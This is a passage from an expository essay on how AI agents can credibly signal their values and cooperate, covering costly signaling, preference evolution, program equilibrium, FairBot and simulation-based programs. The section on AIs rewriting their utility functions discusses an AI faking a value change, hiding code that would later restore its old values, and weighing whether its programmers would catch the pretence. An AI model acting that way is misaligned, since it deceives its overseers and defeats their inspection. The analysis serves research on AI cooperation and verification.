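The agent thus reaches the best outcome without burning any money. Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, prove that the option to burn money is enough to secure the agent's favourite outcome in any finite game where that outcome is unique and neither player would want to leave it, provided the agent can burn money in small enough steps.

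The result is fragile because it assumes that only one player can burn. Ben-Porath and Dekel examine a stag hunt in which both players can burn at the same time. Forward induction then no longer rules out that both burn and then fail to cooperate, since each may have hoped to be the only one sending a signal.

Burning money is not a credible signal between strangers. An exploiter that destroyed 1.5 and then defected against a cooperating partner would get 3.5, more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection. Unless the partner already knows that an agent is a reciprocator, the sacrifice doesn't show that the agent intends to cooperate.

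### Costs that only liars pay

*Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) showed that parties with conflicting interests can signal honestly without waste, contrary to what Zahavi and Grafen both held. In the paper's simplest model, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one without penalty, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality and incurs no penalty. Less drastic penalties also work if they rise sharply enough just above the honest signal.

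Lachmann and colleagues compare peacocks with sparrows, whose black throat patches indicate fighting ability and cost almost nothing to grow. A sparrow that doubts another's patch can test it by starting a fight, and sparrows attack birds whose patches exaggerate their ability. A peahen cannot check a male's genes before mating or punish him afterwards, so the tail itself has to be costly. Lachmann and colleagues apply the sparrow's case to human language, where a lie costs no more to say than the truth but listeners can punish liars.

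Számadó and colleagues go further and reject the handicap principle altogether. They argue that Grafen misinterpreted the 1990 model, in which males signal honestly because exaggerating would do them more harm than good. They also find no evidence that honest signals in nature are costlier than they need to be. Biernaskie (2018) is more conciliatory and explains both costly and effectively cost-free signals with the same general theory. The dispute is partly over what counts as a "handicap", but it matters for AI agents because an honest agent need not waste anything if the penalty for lying is large enough.

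Suppose an investigator examines agents that call themselves reciprocators and fines those it judges to be exploiters. If it never makes a mistake, a fine of 4 removes the exploiter's gain, and reciprocators pay nothing to declare their values. If it instead catches an exploiter with probability *d* and wrongly condemns a reciprocator with probability *e*, a fine *F* deters exploiters when *dF* ≥ 4 and leaves the declaration worthwhile for reciprocators when *eF* ≤ 2. Both conditions can hold only if *d* is at least twice *e*, so the factor of two that ruled out an equal fee now sets the minimum accuracy the investigator needs.

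Conduct may be easier to punish than values. If an agent that calls itself a reciprocator and then defects must pay a fine of more than 2, an exploiter does better to keep its word and get 3. Exploitative agents will then call themselves reciprocators too. A partner can't learn an agent's values from this declaration, but can still rely on it because the fine acts as a commitment device.

*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern between states. A state can spend money in advance to show that it will fight, or make a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. If the embarrassment would be great enough, even a state that would otherwise have backed down will fight. If it would be too small, such a state can bluff, and its adversary sometimes attacks to test the threat.

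### Waste, arbitrary standards and empty rituals

Even a signal that works can leave everyone worse off. If half of Spence's applicants are productive and none of them can signal, the employer pays everyone 1.5. Once education separates them, the less productive get 1, and the more productive get less than 1.5 after subtracting the cost of reaching an education level above 1. Raising the required level further increases the cost without sorting applicants any better.

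In the running example, whether agents benefit from a signal depends on how much they already trust one another. When 40% of agents are reciprocators, everyone gets 1 without a signal. A separating signal sent before agents meet raises the reciprocators' average payoff to 1.8, minus its cost, and doesn't harm exploiters. When 60% are reciprocators, they can already cooperate without a signal and get 1.8 on average. A separating signal would give them 2.2 minus its cost, so they would be worse off if it cost them more than 0.4. It could still persist at any cost up to 1.2, because an agent that stopped sending it would look like an exploiter.

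The standard is partly arbitrary. Any requirement between 1 and 2 works in Spence's model, and groups that the employer can tell apart may get stuck with different requirements. Spence's example is a requirement of 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women who are just as productive. Agents recognisably from different developers could face unequal standards in the same way. Posner (1998), in *Symbols, Signals, and Social Norms in Politics and the Law*, warns that governments cannot easily predict the effect of changing a signal's cost by law, because such games have several equilibria.

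A costly signal may also carry no information. If half the applicants are productive, Spence's model has a pooling equilibrium at any education level below 0.5, in which everyone gets that much education because employers would assume that anyone without it was less productive. In the running example with 60% reciprocators, every agent might likewise pay an uninformative fee of up to 0.8 because partners defect against those who don't pay.

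Sawada and colleagues propose that a state could reduce the waste by committing itself, before it learns how much it will care about a future dispute, to a rule for which signal it will send in each case. The adversary can then use the rule to interpret the signal, so the least costly signal it can recognise is enough. A state that is likely to be determined does best with a rule under which it sends a costly signal only when it is not determined, which reverses the signal's usual meaning. They suggest that laws or automated algorithms could enforce such rules.

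But a rule can be binding without being fully informative. Suppose an AI agent has a 40% chance of being a reciprocator and a 60% chance of being an exploiter, its owner chooses a signaling rule before learning which it is, and its partner is a known reciprocator. With no signal, the partner defects and the agent gets 1. A rule that always reveals the agent's type raises its average payoff to 1.8. But the owner could do better with a rule that gives the good signal to every reciprocator and two thirds of exploiters. After seeing that signal, the partner would put the chance that the agent is a reciprocator at exactly 50%, just enough to justify cooperating, and the agent's average payoff would be 3.4. The partner needs to know how the rule treats exploiters, as well as whether the agent is bound by it.

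## The case for values that can be seen

An agent might acquire good values and let others see them, instead of spending resources to signal them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argues that a self-interested person can benefit from having a conscience. Someone who blushes when lying may get caught, but people have reason to prefer that person as a partner when a deal depends on trust.

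In the running example, we can treat the exploiter's payoffs as the material value of each outcome. A reciprocator gets the same material payoffs but feels 3 units worse about taking advantage of a cooperating partner. If all agents can see each other's types and 40% of them are reciprocators, reciprocators cooperate with each other and average 1.8, while exploiters get only 1. An exploiter that could choose its values would therefore become a reciprocator, and would be better off even by its old values. It would give up the chance to get 5 by exploiting a cooperator, but no partner would cooperate with an agent it could see was an exploiter.

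If agents can't see each other's types, a conscience puts an agent at a disadvantage. When 60% of agents are reciprocators and all the reciprocators cooperate, an exploiter gets 3.4 on average, while a reciprocator gets 1.8.

### Signs that are hard to fake

*道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか* (鵜野, 2021), a detailed Japanese review of Frank's paper, retells an example that Frank borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper loses his nerve and would free his victim if he could trust him not to go to the police. The victim gladly promises silence, but both know that he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling's remedy is for the victim to confess to a crime of his own, so that the kidnapper has something to reveal. A conscience would also work, if the victim had one and the kidnapper could detect it.

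Saying "I have a conscience" is not enough, because it is cheap talk. Frank relies instead on signs that accompany emotion and that people control poorly, such as posture, tone of voice and eye movements. The game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) is unconvinced, and places the claim that people can reliably signal their dispositions this way among arguments that "old Hobbists like myself thought had finally been laid to rest". However, Frank's model requires only that honest people show these signs more often than dishonest people do, not that the signs be fully reliable.

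In the model, as 鵜野 describes it, each person is honest or dishonest and gives off a signal that others can measure. Honest people's signals average 3 and dishonest people's average 2, with enough random variation that the two ranges overlap. Two people can enter a joint venture with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, or a safer one that pays each as much as mutual defection would. Everyone wants a partner with a high signal, so people end up with partners whose signals are about as high as their own.

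When honest people are very rare, they trust only partners whose signals are too high for any dishonest person to produce. About 14% of honest people have such signals. They find each other and cooperate, while everyone else takes the safe payoff. Honesty spreads because honest people earn more on average. When nearly everyone is honest, people trust all but those with the lowest signals, so about 86% of dishonest people are trusted and dishonesty spreads. At some mixture between these extremes, both types earn the same, and the population returns to that mixture after a small disturbance.

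### Why checking leaves some mimics

Mimics survive even perfect inspection if inspecting a partner lowers an agent's payoff. Suppose two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and an agent that cheats a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 0. Checking a partner always reveals the truth but reduces the checker's payoff by 1. If a share *h* of the population is honest, an honest agent that cooperates without checking gets 4*h* on average. One that checks until it finds an honest partner gets 4 − 1 = 3, if the reduction applies only once. Checking is worthwhile only when 4*h* is less than 3, meaning fewer than 3/4 of the population are honest.

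Below that level, honest agents check and get 3 each. Dishonest agents can pair only with each other and get 2, so the honest share grows. Above that level, nobody checks. An honest agent then gets 4*h*, while a dishonest one gets 6*h* + 2(1 − *h*), which is always 2 more, so the honest share shrinks. The population therefore stays near 3/4 honest, and dishonest agents survive because honest agents stop checking when most partners are honest.

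Unreliable checks let more mimics survive. In a numerical example that 鵜野 works through, where signals overlap and the loss from checking is smaller relative to the other payoffs, honest people would stop checking if 87.5% of the population were honest. But the honest share never reaches that level and settles between about 48% and 63%.

*Preferences and Cooperation* (Harris, 2018) shows that easy checking can even prevent reciprocity from taking hold. Reciprocators value mutual cooperation above its material benefit, so they may give up more to find it than they gain materially. Suppose cooperation raises an agent's material payoff by 2, reciprocators value it as if it were 6, and each check lowers the payoff by 0.1. Reciprocators will start checking when they make up about 1.7% of agents, but the material gain doesn't make up for the loss until they reach 5%. Between those levels they earn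 less than exploiters, who don't check, so a small group of reciprocators cannot grow to 5%. Reducing the loss per check to 0.01 shifts this range to between 0.17% and 0.5% but doesn't eliminate it. Harris finds this obstacle when cooperation has only a modest material benefit or when the taste for reciprocity is intense. If the material benefit is large, easy checking helps reciprocators spread.

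### What evolution does to visible and hidden values

Economists who study how values spread call Frank's kind of reasoning the indirect evolutionary approach. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, trace its standard form to work by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari in 1992. An agent's preferences determine its actions, and its actions determine its material payoff. Preferences that bring higher material payoffs become more common, whether or not the agent wants those payoffs.

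The best-known general results come from Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), which allows any preferences to appear. If agents can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient, meaning here that agents could not all earn more by playing differently. If they cannot see them, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs.

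The argument for efficiency resembles the secret handshake argument, in which newcomers cooperate only with each other and so earn more than the incumbents. An exploiter could learn a handshake, but when preferences are visible, newcomers recognise each other by their preferences instead. An exploiter cannot imitate these, because any agent with a reciprocator's preferences is a reciprocator.

If agents can't see each other's preferences, they can't treat a partner better because of what it wants. In a population of cooperating reciprocators, each gets a payoff of 3, while a single hidden exploiter gets 5. More generally, if agents don't maximize their own payoffs against their partners, a newcomer that does will get a higher payoff and spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection.

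Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also consider agents that see a partner's preferences only some of the time. A stable outcome must still be efficient when agents nearly always see these preferences, and it must still be a Nash equilibrium when they hardly ever do. But some inefficient equilibria that are stable when preferences are invisible can break down if agents have even a tiny chance of seeing a partner's preferences perfectly.

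Mutual defection in the running example is one of these. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of seeing its partner's preferences, and some newcomers cooperate whenever they recognise one of their own. When two newcomers meet and there is any recognition, usually only one recognises the other. That one cooperates and gets 0 while its partner gets 5, so their total is 5 instead of the 2 they would have got by both defecting. Newcomers therefore average about 1.03 each when they meet, slightly more than the incumbents' 1, and they lose nothing against incumbents. They have to be more generous than a reciprocator, which would not cooperate with a partner that had probably failed to recognise it.

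Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that this fragility depends on how accurate the rare glimpses are. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player that switched would do worse) is stable, however often agents receive the signal. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of a population and are twice as likely as incumbents to show a certain sign. An agent that sees the sign should put the chance that its partner is a newcomer at only about 2%. A newcomer that cooperates on that evidence will give nearly all its help to incumbents that exploit it. Occasional proof of a partner's values may therefore help cooperation more than a weak impression of every partner.

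### Where the visibility comes from

The economist Larry Samuelson, who wrote a critical assessment of the indirect approach with Arthur Robson in 2011, objects that such models assume that preferences are observable without explaining why. The objection is serious because if evolution can produce any preferences, it should also be able to produce an agent that looks like a reciprocator and acts like an exploiter. Such an agent would score 5 with partners against whom a real reciprocator scores 3. Assuming observability rules this agent out but doesn't explain why anyone should believe what they see.

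Agents may need to see each other's preferences even if they can choose their partners. In one version of Wang and Wu's model, agents see only labels and know how common each type is under each label. Two agents can leave their partners for each other if both would gain. But an agent that wants efficient cooperation first and its own gain second can get stuck in a bad match, because it fears that whoever accepts its offer will be another type and take advantage of it.

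A parochial efficient agent, as Wang and Wu call it, does not have this fear. It cares only about dealings with its own type and wants the largest joint payoff from them. It gains nothing from dealing with other types, however they behave, so it loses nothing by leaving a bad match. Wang and Wu prove that in every stable outcome, agents pair with others who carry the same label, and play is efficient under any label that parochial efficient agents might carry. These agents therefore earn at least as much on average as any rival type.

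The reply answers only part of Samuelson's objection, because agents must still have correct beliefs about the labels and be able to change partners freely. Wang and Wu suggest informally that labels could become more precise as others observe which agents accept a new partnership and how those agents then behave. That wouldn't stop an exploiter that needs to cheat only once. A parochial agent is also a poor partner for a well-meaning stranger, since it gains nothing from cooperating with other types.

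Deception may also burden the deceiver. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let preferences evolve together with the mental capacity to signal false ones. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton write in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that the stable strategies in this model depend on how the burden of that capacity compares with its benefits.

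DiGiovanni and colleagues study a related penalty, on complicated strategies in general. In a single game, an agent that always takes the same action avoids the penalty for working out what its partner wants, so agents with fixed actions outcompete the others and end up at the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Across many games, the penalties for having a separate rule for each one add up. In numerical experiments where the penalty for such rules was large enough, populations converged on agents that apply one set of values in every game, including some concern about their partners' payoffs.

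That concern can be hostile. In the main example, each agent chooses a number *a*, and agent *i* receives a payoff of *aᵢ*(κ*aⱼ* + *m* − *aᵢ*), where *m* is a positive constant and κ measures how much its partner's action helps or hurts it. Each agent values its own payoff plus α times its partner's. If agents know each other's values and can have only values of this form, the stable level of concern is α = κ/(2 − κ), which is negative when κ is negative.

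| Effect of partner's action, κ | Stable concern for partner, α | Payoff with stable values | Payoff if both are selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.469*m*² | 0.444*m*² |
| −1 | −1/3 | 0.094*m*² | 0.111*m*² |

When agents' actions hurt each other, visible spite helps an agent by making its partner back down, but two spiteful agents each do worse than two selfish ones. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, newcomers that treated each other better would replace the spiteful agents. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that these newcomers need a more complex strategy, since they must imitate the incumbents as well as cooperate with each other, and that a penalty for complexity can keep them out. If such penalties discourage deception, they may also protect bad values that are simple.

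DiGiovanni and colleagues do not claim to have explained observability either. They assume that agents know each other's values, citing earlier proofs that players can learn these values through repeated interaction under certain conditions, and acknowledge that agents often have an incentive to mislead.

### An AI that rewrites its own values

Evolution takes generations to change an agent's values, but an advanced AI might change its own in one step. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an artificial general intelligence could gain by rewriting its utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes by how much the AI values them. They build on Steve Omohundro's 2008 suggestion that an AI might deter attackers by adding a desire for revenge to its values and revealing it.

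Miller and colleagues expect an AI to want such a change mainly when it believes the change would serve its old values better, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would not care how others treated it, so it would probably keep its original values.

An AI can do better by its old values if it gives them up than if it keeps them and copies the behaviour of its changed self, because other agents respond to its values as well as its behaviour. For example, an exploiter that faces a known reciprocator gets 1. If it visibly lowers the value it places on taking advantage of a cooperating partner from 5 to 2, it becomes a reciprocator, its partner can cooperate, and it gets 3. A promise to cooperate would not have raised its payoff.

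The option to rewrite their values also affects AIs that don't use it. If others know an AI could make itself strongly dislike lying, its failure to do so is evidence that it intends to lie. A good reputation may also become less reassuring, because an AI has less to lose by breaking its word if it can later regain trust by rewriting its values.

An AI might make its values observable by showing its code, by redesigning itself so that its goals are easier to read, or by letting a program inspect it and reveal only its utility function. Its actions would also reveal some of what it wants, and it would sometimes have to act against its own interests to hide this. How much any of these methods could prove is a separate technical question.

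Making the change permanent can lead to an outcome that an AI's original values would oppose. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To form an alliance, both adopt values that give equal weight to each. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their new values, the extra thumbtacks justify accepting the demand, so they agree, and the first AI ends up hating paperclips. It could have protected itself by ruling out in advance any later change that its original values would reject, but a partner has less reason to trust new values that come with conditions protecting the old ones.

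Competition could push the process much further. If many equally advanced AIs are struggling to survive, and those with more trustworthy values get more resources, each has a reason to give up a little more of its original goals than its rivals do. Miller and colleagues conclude that the survivors might keep almost none of those goals unless they could agree on a limit and enforce it. This conclusion depends on strong assumptions, including that a slight disadvantage is fatal and that all the AIs have the same technology.

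### Displaying one set of values and acting on another

A blush is informative because people can't easily control it. But an AI able to rewrite its values could presumably also rewrite whatever displays them. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI would rather fake a change to its values than make one, and they expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake.

In the running example, an exploiter that becomes a reciprocator gets 3 from a known reciprocator that recognises the change. An exploiter that fakes the change gets 5 if its partner believes it and 1 if not. By the exploiter's original values, faking is better if it works more than half the time. If partners recognise only 80% of genuine changes and defect against the rest, a genuine change yields 2.6 on average, and faking is better if it works more than 40% of the time. The exploiter therefore has a reason to change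 only if partners are at least twice as likely to accept a real change as a fake one.

The effort that deception takes protects less against software than against animals. Every animal that mimics another has to grow and maintain its own disguise, but a developer can write a deceptive program once and copy it. If writing the program used 1,000 units and it always worked, it would gain 2 units more per encounter than a genuine change and recover the initial 1,000 after 500 encounters.

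Intelligence alone may not determine whether an AI can hide its values. In a story that Miller and colleagues use to introduce their argument, an AI considers pretending to change its values but decides against it because, at its current level of intelligence, its programmers would probably catch it. A more intelligent AI might decide to pretend, unless its inspectors had improved as much.

Even a genuine change in values might not last. Before changing, an AI could hide a program near its code that would later restore its old values. The changed AI would not want them back, so Miller and colleagues predict that it would spend resources searching itself for such a program. Its partner would have to search too, because even an accurate reading of the AI's current values would not show whether a hidden program will later change them.

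## The case that shared code makes statements of values unnecessary

Two agents may not need to know each other's values if each can read the program that will act for the other. An exploiter can submit a program that cooperates as reliably as a reciprocator's, and a partner that can verify this from the code doesn't need to know what the exploiter wants. In the running example, only the 16 pairs of reciprocators in every 100 would cooperate if the agents could see each other's values, but all 100 pairs could get 3 each if the agents could submit programs that read each other.

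### Programs that read each other

John von Neumann pointed out in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, built a game on this observation. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses its own player's action. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Each would rather both open their space than neither, but would most like only the other to open theirs, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

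Either player could submit a copy-checker, a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If two exploiters submit the same copy-checker, their programs will cooperate.

1. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match, and cooperates. Both exploiters get 3.
2. If one exploiter submits any other program, the texts differ, so its partner's copy-checker defects.
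3. An exploiter gets at most 1 from a defecting partner, so it loses by switching.

The two copy-checkers are therefore in a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by replacing its program. An exploiter would still like to defect while its partner cooperates, but it cannot change its action without changing its program, and its partner's program responds to that change. A reciprocator also gets at most 1 by switching, so the equilibrium exists whatever the players' types are, and neither has to reveal its type.

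In Tennenholtz's game, one computer runs both programs, so the code each program reads is the code that runs. Agents run by different parties may not have this guarantee. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to donate to other charities. The charity could publish the system's source code, and other charities could write their own systems to respond to it.

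### Which bargains shared code can support

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. An exploiter's threat point is 1. All the players submit the same program, which contains an agreed plan. If the texts match, each player carries out its part of the plan. If one text differs, the other players switch to strategies that hold its owner to its threat point. The players can therefore sustain in equilibrium any payoffs they could produce by choosing their actions independently, provided that each gets at least its threat point.

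This includes very unequal bargains. Two exploiters could submit programs under which the first always cooperates and the second cooperates only a third of the time. The first would average 1 and the second about 4.33. The first gains nothing by switching, because its partner would then hold it to 1 anyway. Shared code makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on it, because mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. A program that always defects is a best response to another that always defects.

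*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) extends the analysis to other conditional commitments, such as contracts and price-matching advertisements. In one example, a divorcing couple in a Prisoner's Dilemma can hire tough lawyers, who are always aggressive, or flexible ones, who cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses hire one, both cooperate.

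Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring each commitment to depend on the other player's commitment, not on the resulting action. A shop's advertisement would then have to determine a price for every advertisement its competitor might post. The copy-checker meets this requirement because it checks only the other program's text.

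Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem also covers outcomes that Tennenholtz's does not. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. When they choose independently, the best equal result is an average of 3.125 each, reached when each fights five eighths of the time. If a coin toss decided which of them gave way, they would average 5 each. With Kalai and colleagues' commitments, the players can carry out such a toss jointly, so neither can rig it. Players can also decline to commit and play the original game.

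### Why checking for a copy is brittle

A copy-checker cooperates only if two authors have written exactly the same text. As Oesterheld tells Filan, one extra space would break the match. So would writing the same rule in a different order, as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate".

Authors who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, and an exploiter's promise to submit it is more credible than a promise to cooperate in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. If an exploiter announces that it will submit a particular copy-checker, and its partner believes this and submits the same one, the exploiter does best to keep its word. It would gain nothing from being believed if it submitted a program that always defects, because the partner's copy-checker would defect against it. But authors who work separately, perhaps years apart, on programs that do much more than play one game are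 unlikely to produce identical texts.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, expect programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves to split into cliques that defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to judge each one in advance. Checking for a looser resemblance can be worse, because exploiters can easily copy a word in a program. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained a particular word. He remembers that the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

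Later researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its author wrote it. Oesterheld calls this property robustness, and concedes that the notion is intuitive and that researchers usually don't define it formally.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that its partner will too.

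A program that has to finish its search needs a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe a version of FairBot that tries every string of up to *k* characters in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof. They also describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. With a limit of ten characters, this second program cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. It finds a proof and defects when the limit is a billion characters.

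Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although the reasoning seems circular. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one might expect both searches for a proof to fail. They succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem applies to proof systems that can express statements about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The notation □*P* means that *P* has a proof in the system. According to the theorem, if the system can prove that □*P* implies *P*, then it can prove *P*.

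Let *A* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of *A*, so □*A* implies *B*. In the same way, □*B* implies *A*. A proof of "*A* and *B*" yields a proof of each part, so

□(*A* and *B*) implies (*A* and *B*).

The system can establish all of this from the two programs' code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "*A* and *B*". Each FairBot then finds the proof it is searching for, and both cooperate.

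The theorem's proof is not circular, though the theorem may look circular. The proof relies on a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* has a proof, then *P*". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such sentences.

1. Suppose that *L* has a proof. The system can check this proof, so it can also prove that *L* has one. Combining that with *L*, it can prove *P*.
2. By assumption, if *P* has a proof, then *P* holds. So if *L* has a proof, then *P* holds.
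3. Step 2 is equivalent to *L*, so the system has just proved *L*.
4. Since *L* has a proof, *P* holds by step 2.

Neither FairBot has to follow an endless chain of predictions about predictions. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the result still holds when each program considers only proofs up to some large enough length. FairBots can also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that they don't need to use the same proof system.

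However, two copies of the program that cooperates unless it proves the other will defect will both defect, by the same argument with the two actions exchanged. When this program meets FairBot, it cooperates and FairBot defects. That result was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved it for a specific proof system and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in both programs turns each into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. FairBot can't be the one that cooperates, because it never cooperates with a program that defects.

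Duclaux and colleagues also correct a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner will defect". The program defects against everyone, even an unconditional cooperator, with which Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate. If the program found a proof of the statement, it would defect, which would make the "if" part false and the whole statement true. The statement therefore satisfies the condition of Löb's theorem, so the program does find a proof. Since specialists can misjudge a program of a few lines, an agent shouldn't rely on a quick reading of its partner's code.

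Proof search also takes a lot of computation. Duclaux and colleagues note that the searches are finite but impractical, so they determined the outcomes by proving how the programs behave instead of running them. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if the partner is a large neural network, it may be difficult or even impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

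### Simulating the partner

An agent could instead run its partner's program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate with a small probability ε without simulating its partner. Otherwise, the program simulates its partner playing against it and copies the partner's simulated move. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

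When two such programs meet, each run either cooperates at once or starts one more simulation. The chain of simulations stops only when a run cooperates at once. Every earlier run copies that action, so both programs cooperate. With ε = 1/10, the chain lasts ten runs on average and has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of going beyond a hundred.

Whether a partner can gain by exploiting the program depends on ε. A partner that always defects gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4ε, which is less than 3 if ε is below 1/2. But a partner that defects only occasionally can do better than one that always defects.

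Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *p* each time it runs, and that its simulated run and its real run use independent random numbers. The simulating program then cooperates with probability *q* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the partner's average payoff is

3*pq* + 5(1 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*p*².

Full cooperation (*p* = 1) gives 3, and the slope of the payoff there is 1 − 3ε. If ε is at most 1/3, the payoff rises up to *p* = 1, so the partner can't gain by deviating. If ε is larger, the partner gains by defecting occasionally. With ε = 0.4, a partner that always defects gets 2.6, but one that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02.

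The safe limit depends on the payoffs. It is 2/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma that Oesterheld (2022) uses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, where exploiting a cooperator is worth 4 instead of 5. A smaller ε reduces what the program loses to defectors but makes it slower. The table uses the running example's payoffs for two exploiters, one of which submits the simulating program.

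| ε | Average length of chain when two simulating programs meet | Payoff of a partner that always defects | Simulating player's payoff against that partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 runs | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 1/10 | 10 runs | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 1/100 | 100 runs | 1.04 | 0.99 |

Long chains of simulation can prevent cooperation between well-meaning agents. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its partner and copies the partner's move, but defects if the simulation takes more than a second. This program will defect against a slow partner even though it isn't designed to exploit anyone.

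Unlike copy-checkers, the simulating program and FairBot can cooperate with each other. The simulating program cooperates whenever FairBot does, and FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program will. So if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates, it cooperates, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that two other proof-based programs also cooperate with both of them and with each other if ε is small enough. Agents whose developers chose different methods could therefore cooperate in this game.

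### Three or more players

With more players, the simulations can multiply. If each program simulates two others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts 2 − 2ε more runs on average. With ε = 1/10, that is 1.8 runs, which compounds to about 357 runs at the tenth level of simulation. A program could simulate one randomly chosen partner instead, but Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which this doesn't work.

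In their game, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 to all three players and taking 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 units from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 takes the 8 and goes unpunished, it gets 11. If player 1 moves 3 units away from it, it still gets 8, which is more than it gets by giving. Its payoff falls to 5 only if player 3 also stops giving, so both of the others have to punish player 2 to deter it.

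If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 is cheating or punishing player 3 for cheating. Player 1 therefore doesn't know which of them to punish.

Cooper and colleagues' solution is to give all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats the count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. To find out what happened in those rounds, it simulates all the players with the beginning of the sequence removed, which places them in earlier rounds. Each simulated program has fewer earlier rounds to simulate, so the simulations eventually end. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds come after its own, so it can't detect that it is in a simulation.

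With shared random numbers, these programs can support any outcome in which players coordinate their choices and each gets more than its threat point. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot support every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem. They can still support full cooperation in the three-player example, because each player's action there changes the others' payoffs by an amount that doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

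### Seeing only part of the code

An agent often won't know its partner's full code. It may have only some test results, or know only that both of them run on models from the same family. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), study games in which each player submits a policy that observes only one number, which measures how much the two policies differ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they focus on policies that cooperate when the difference is below a threshold and defect when it is above.

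Suppose two exploiters submit identical policies of this kind, and each policy correctly recognises the other as similar 90% of the time, independently of the other. Each exploiter then averages 2.89. If one exploiter instead submits a policy that always defects, and its partner mistakes this policy for a similar one with probability *d*, the defecting exploiter averages 1 + 4*d*. Switching raises its average only if *d* is more than about 47%, so even a rough measure of similarity could deter the switch.

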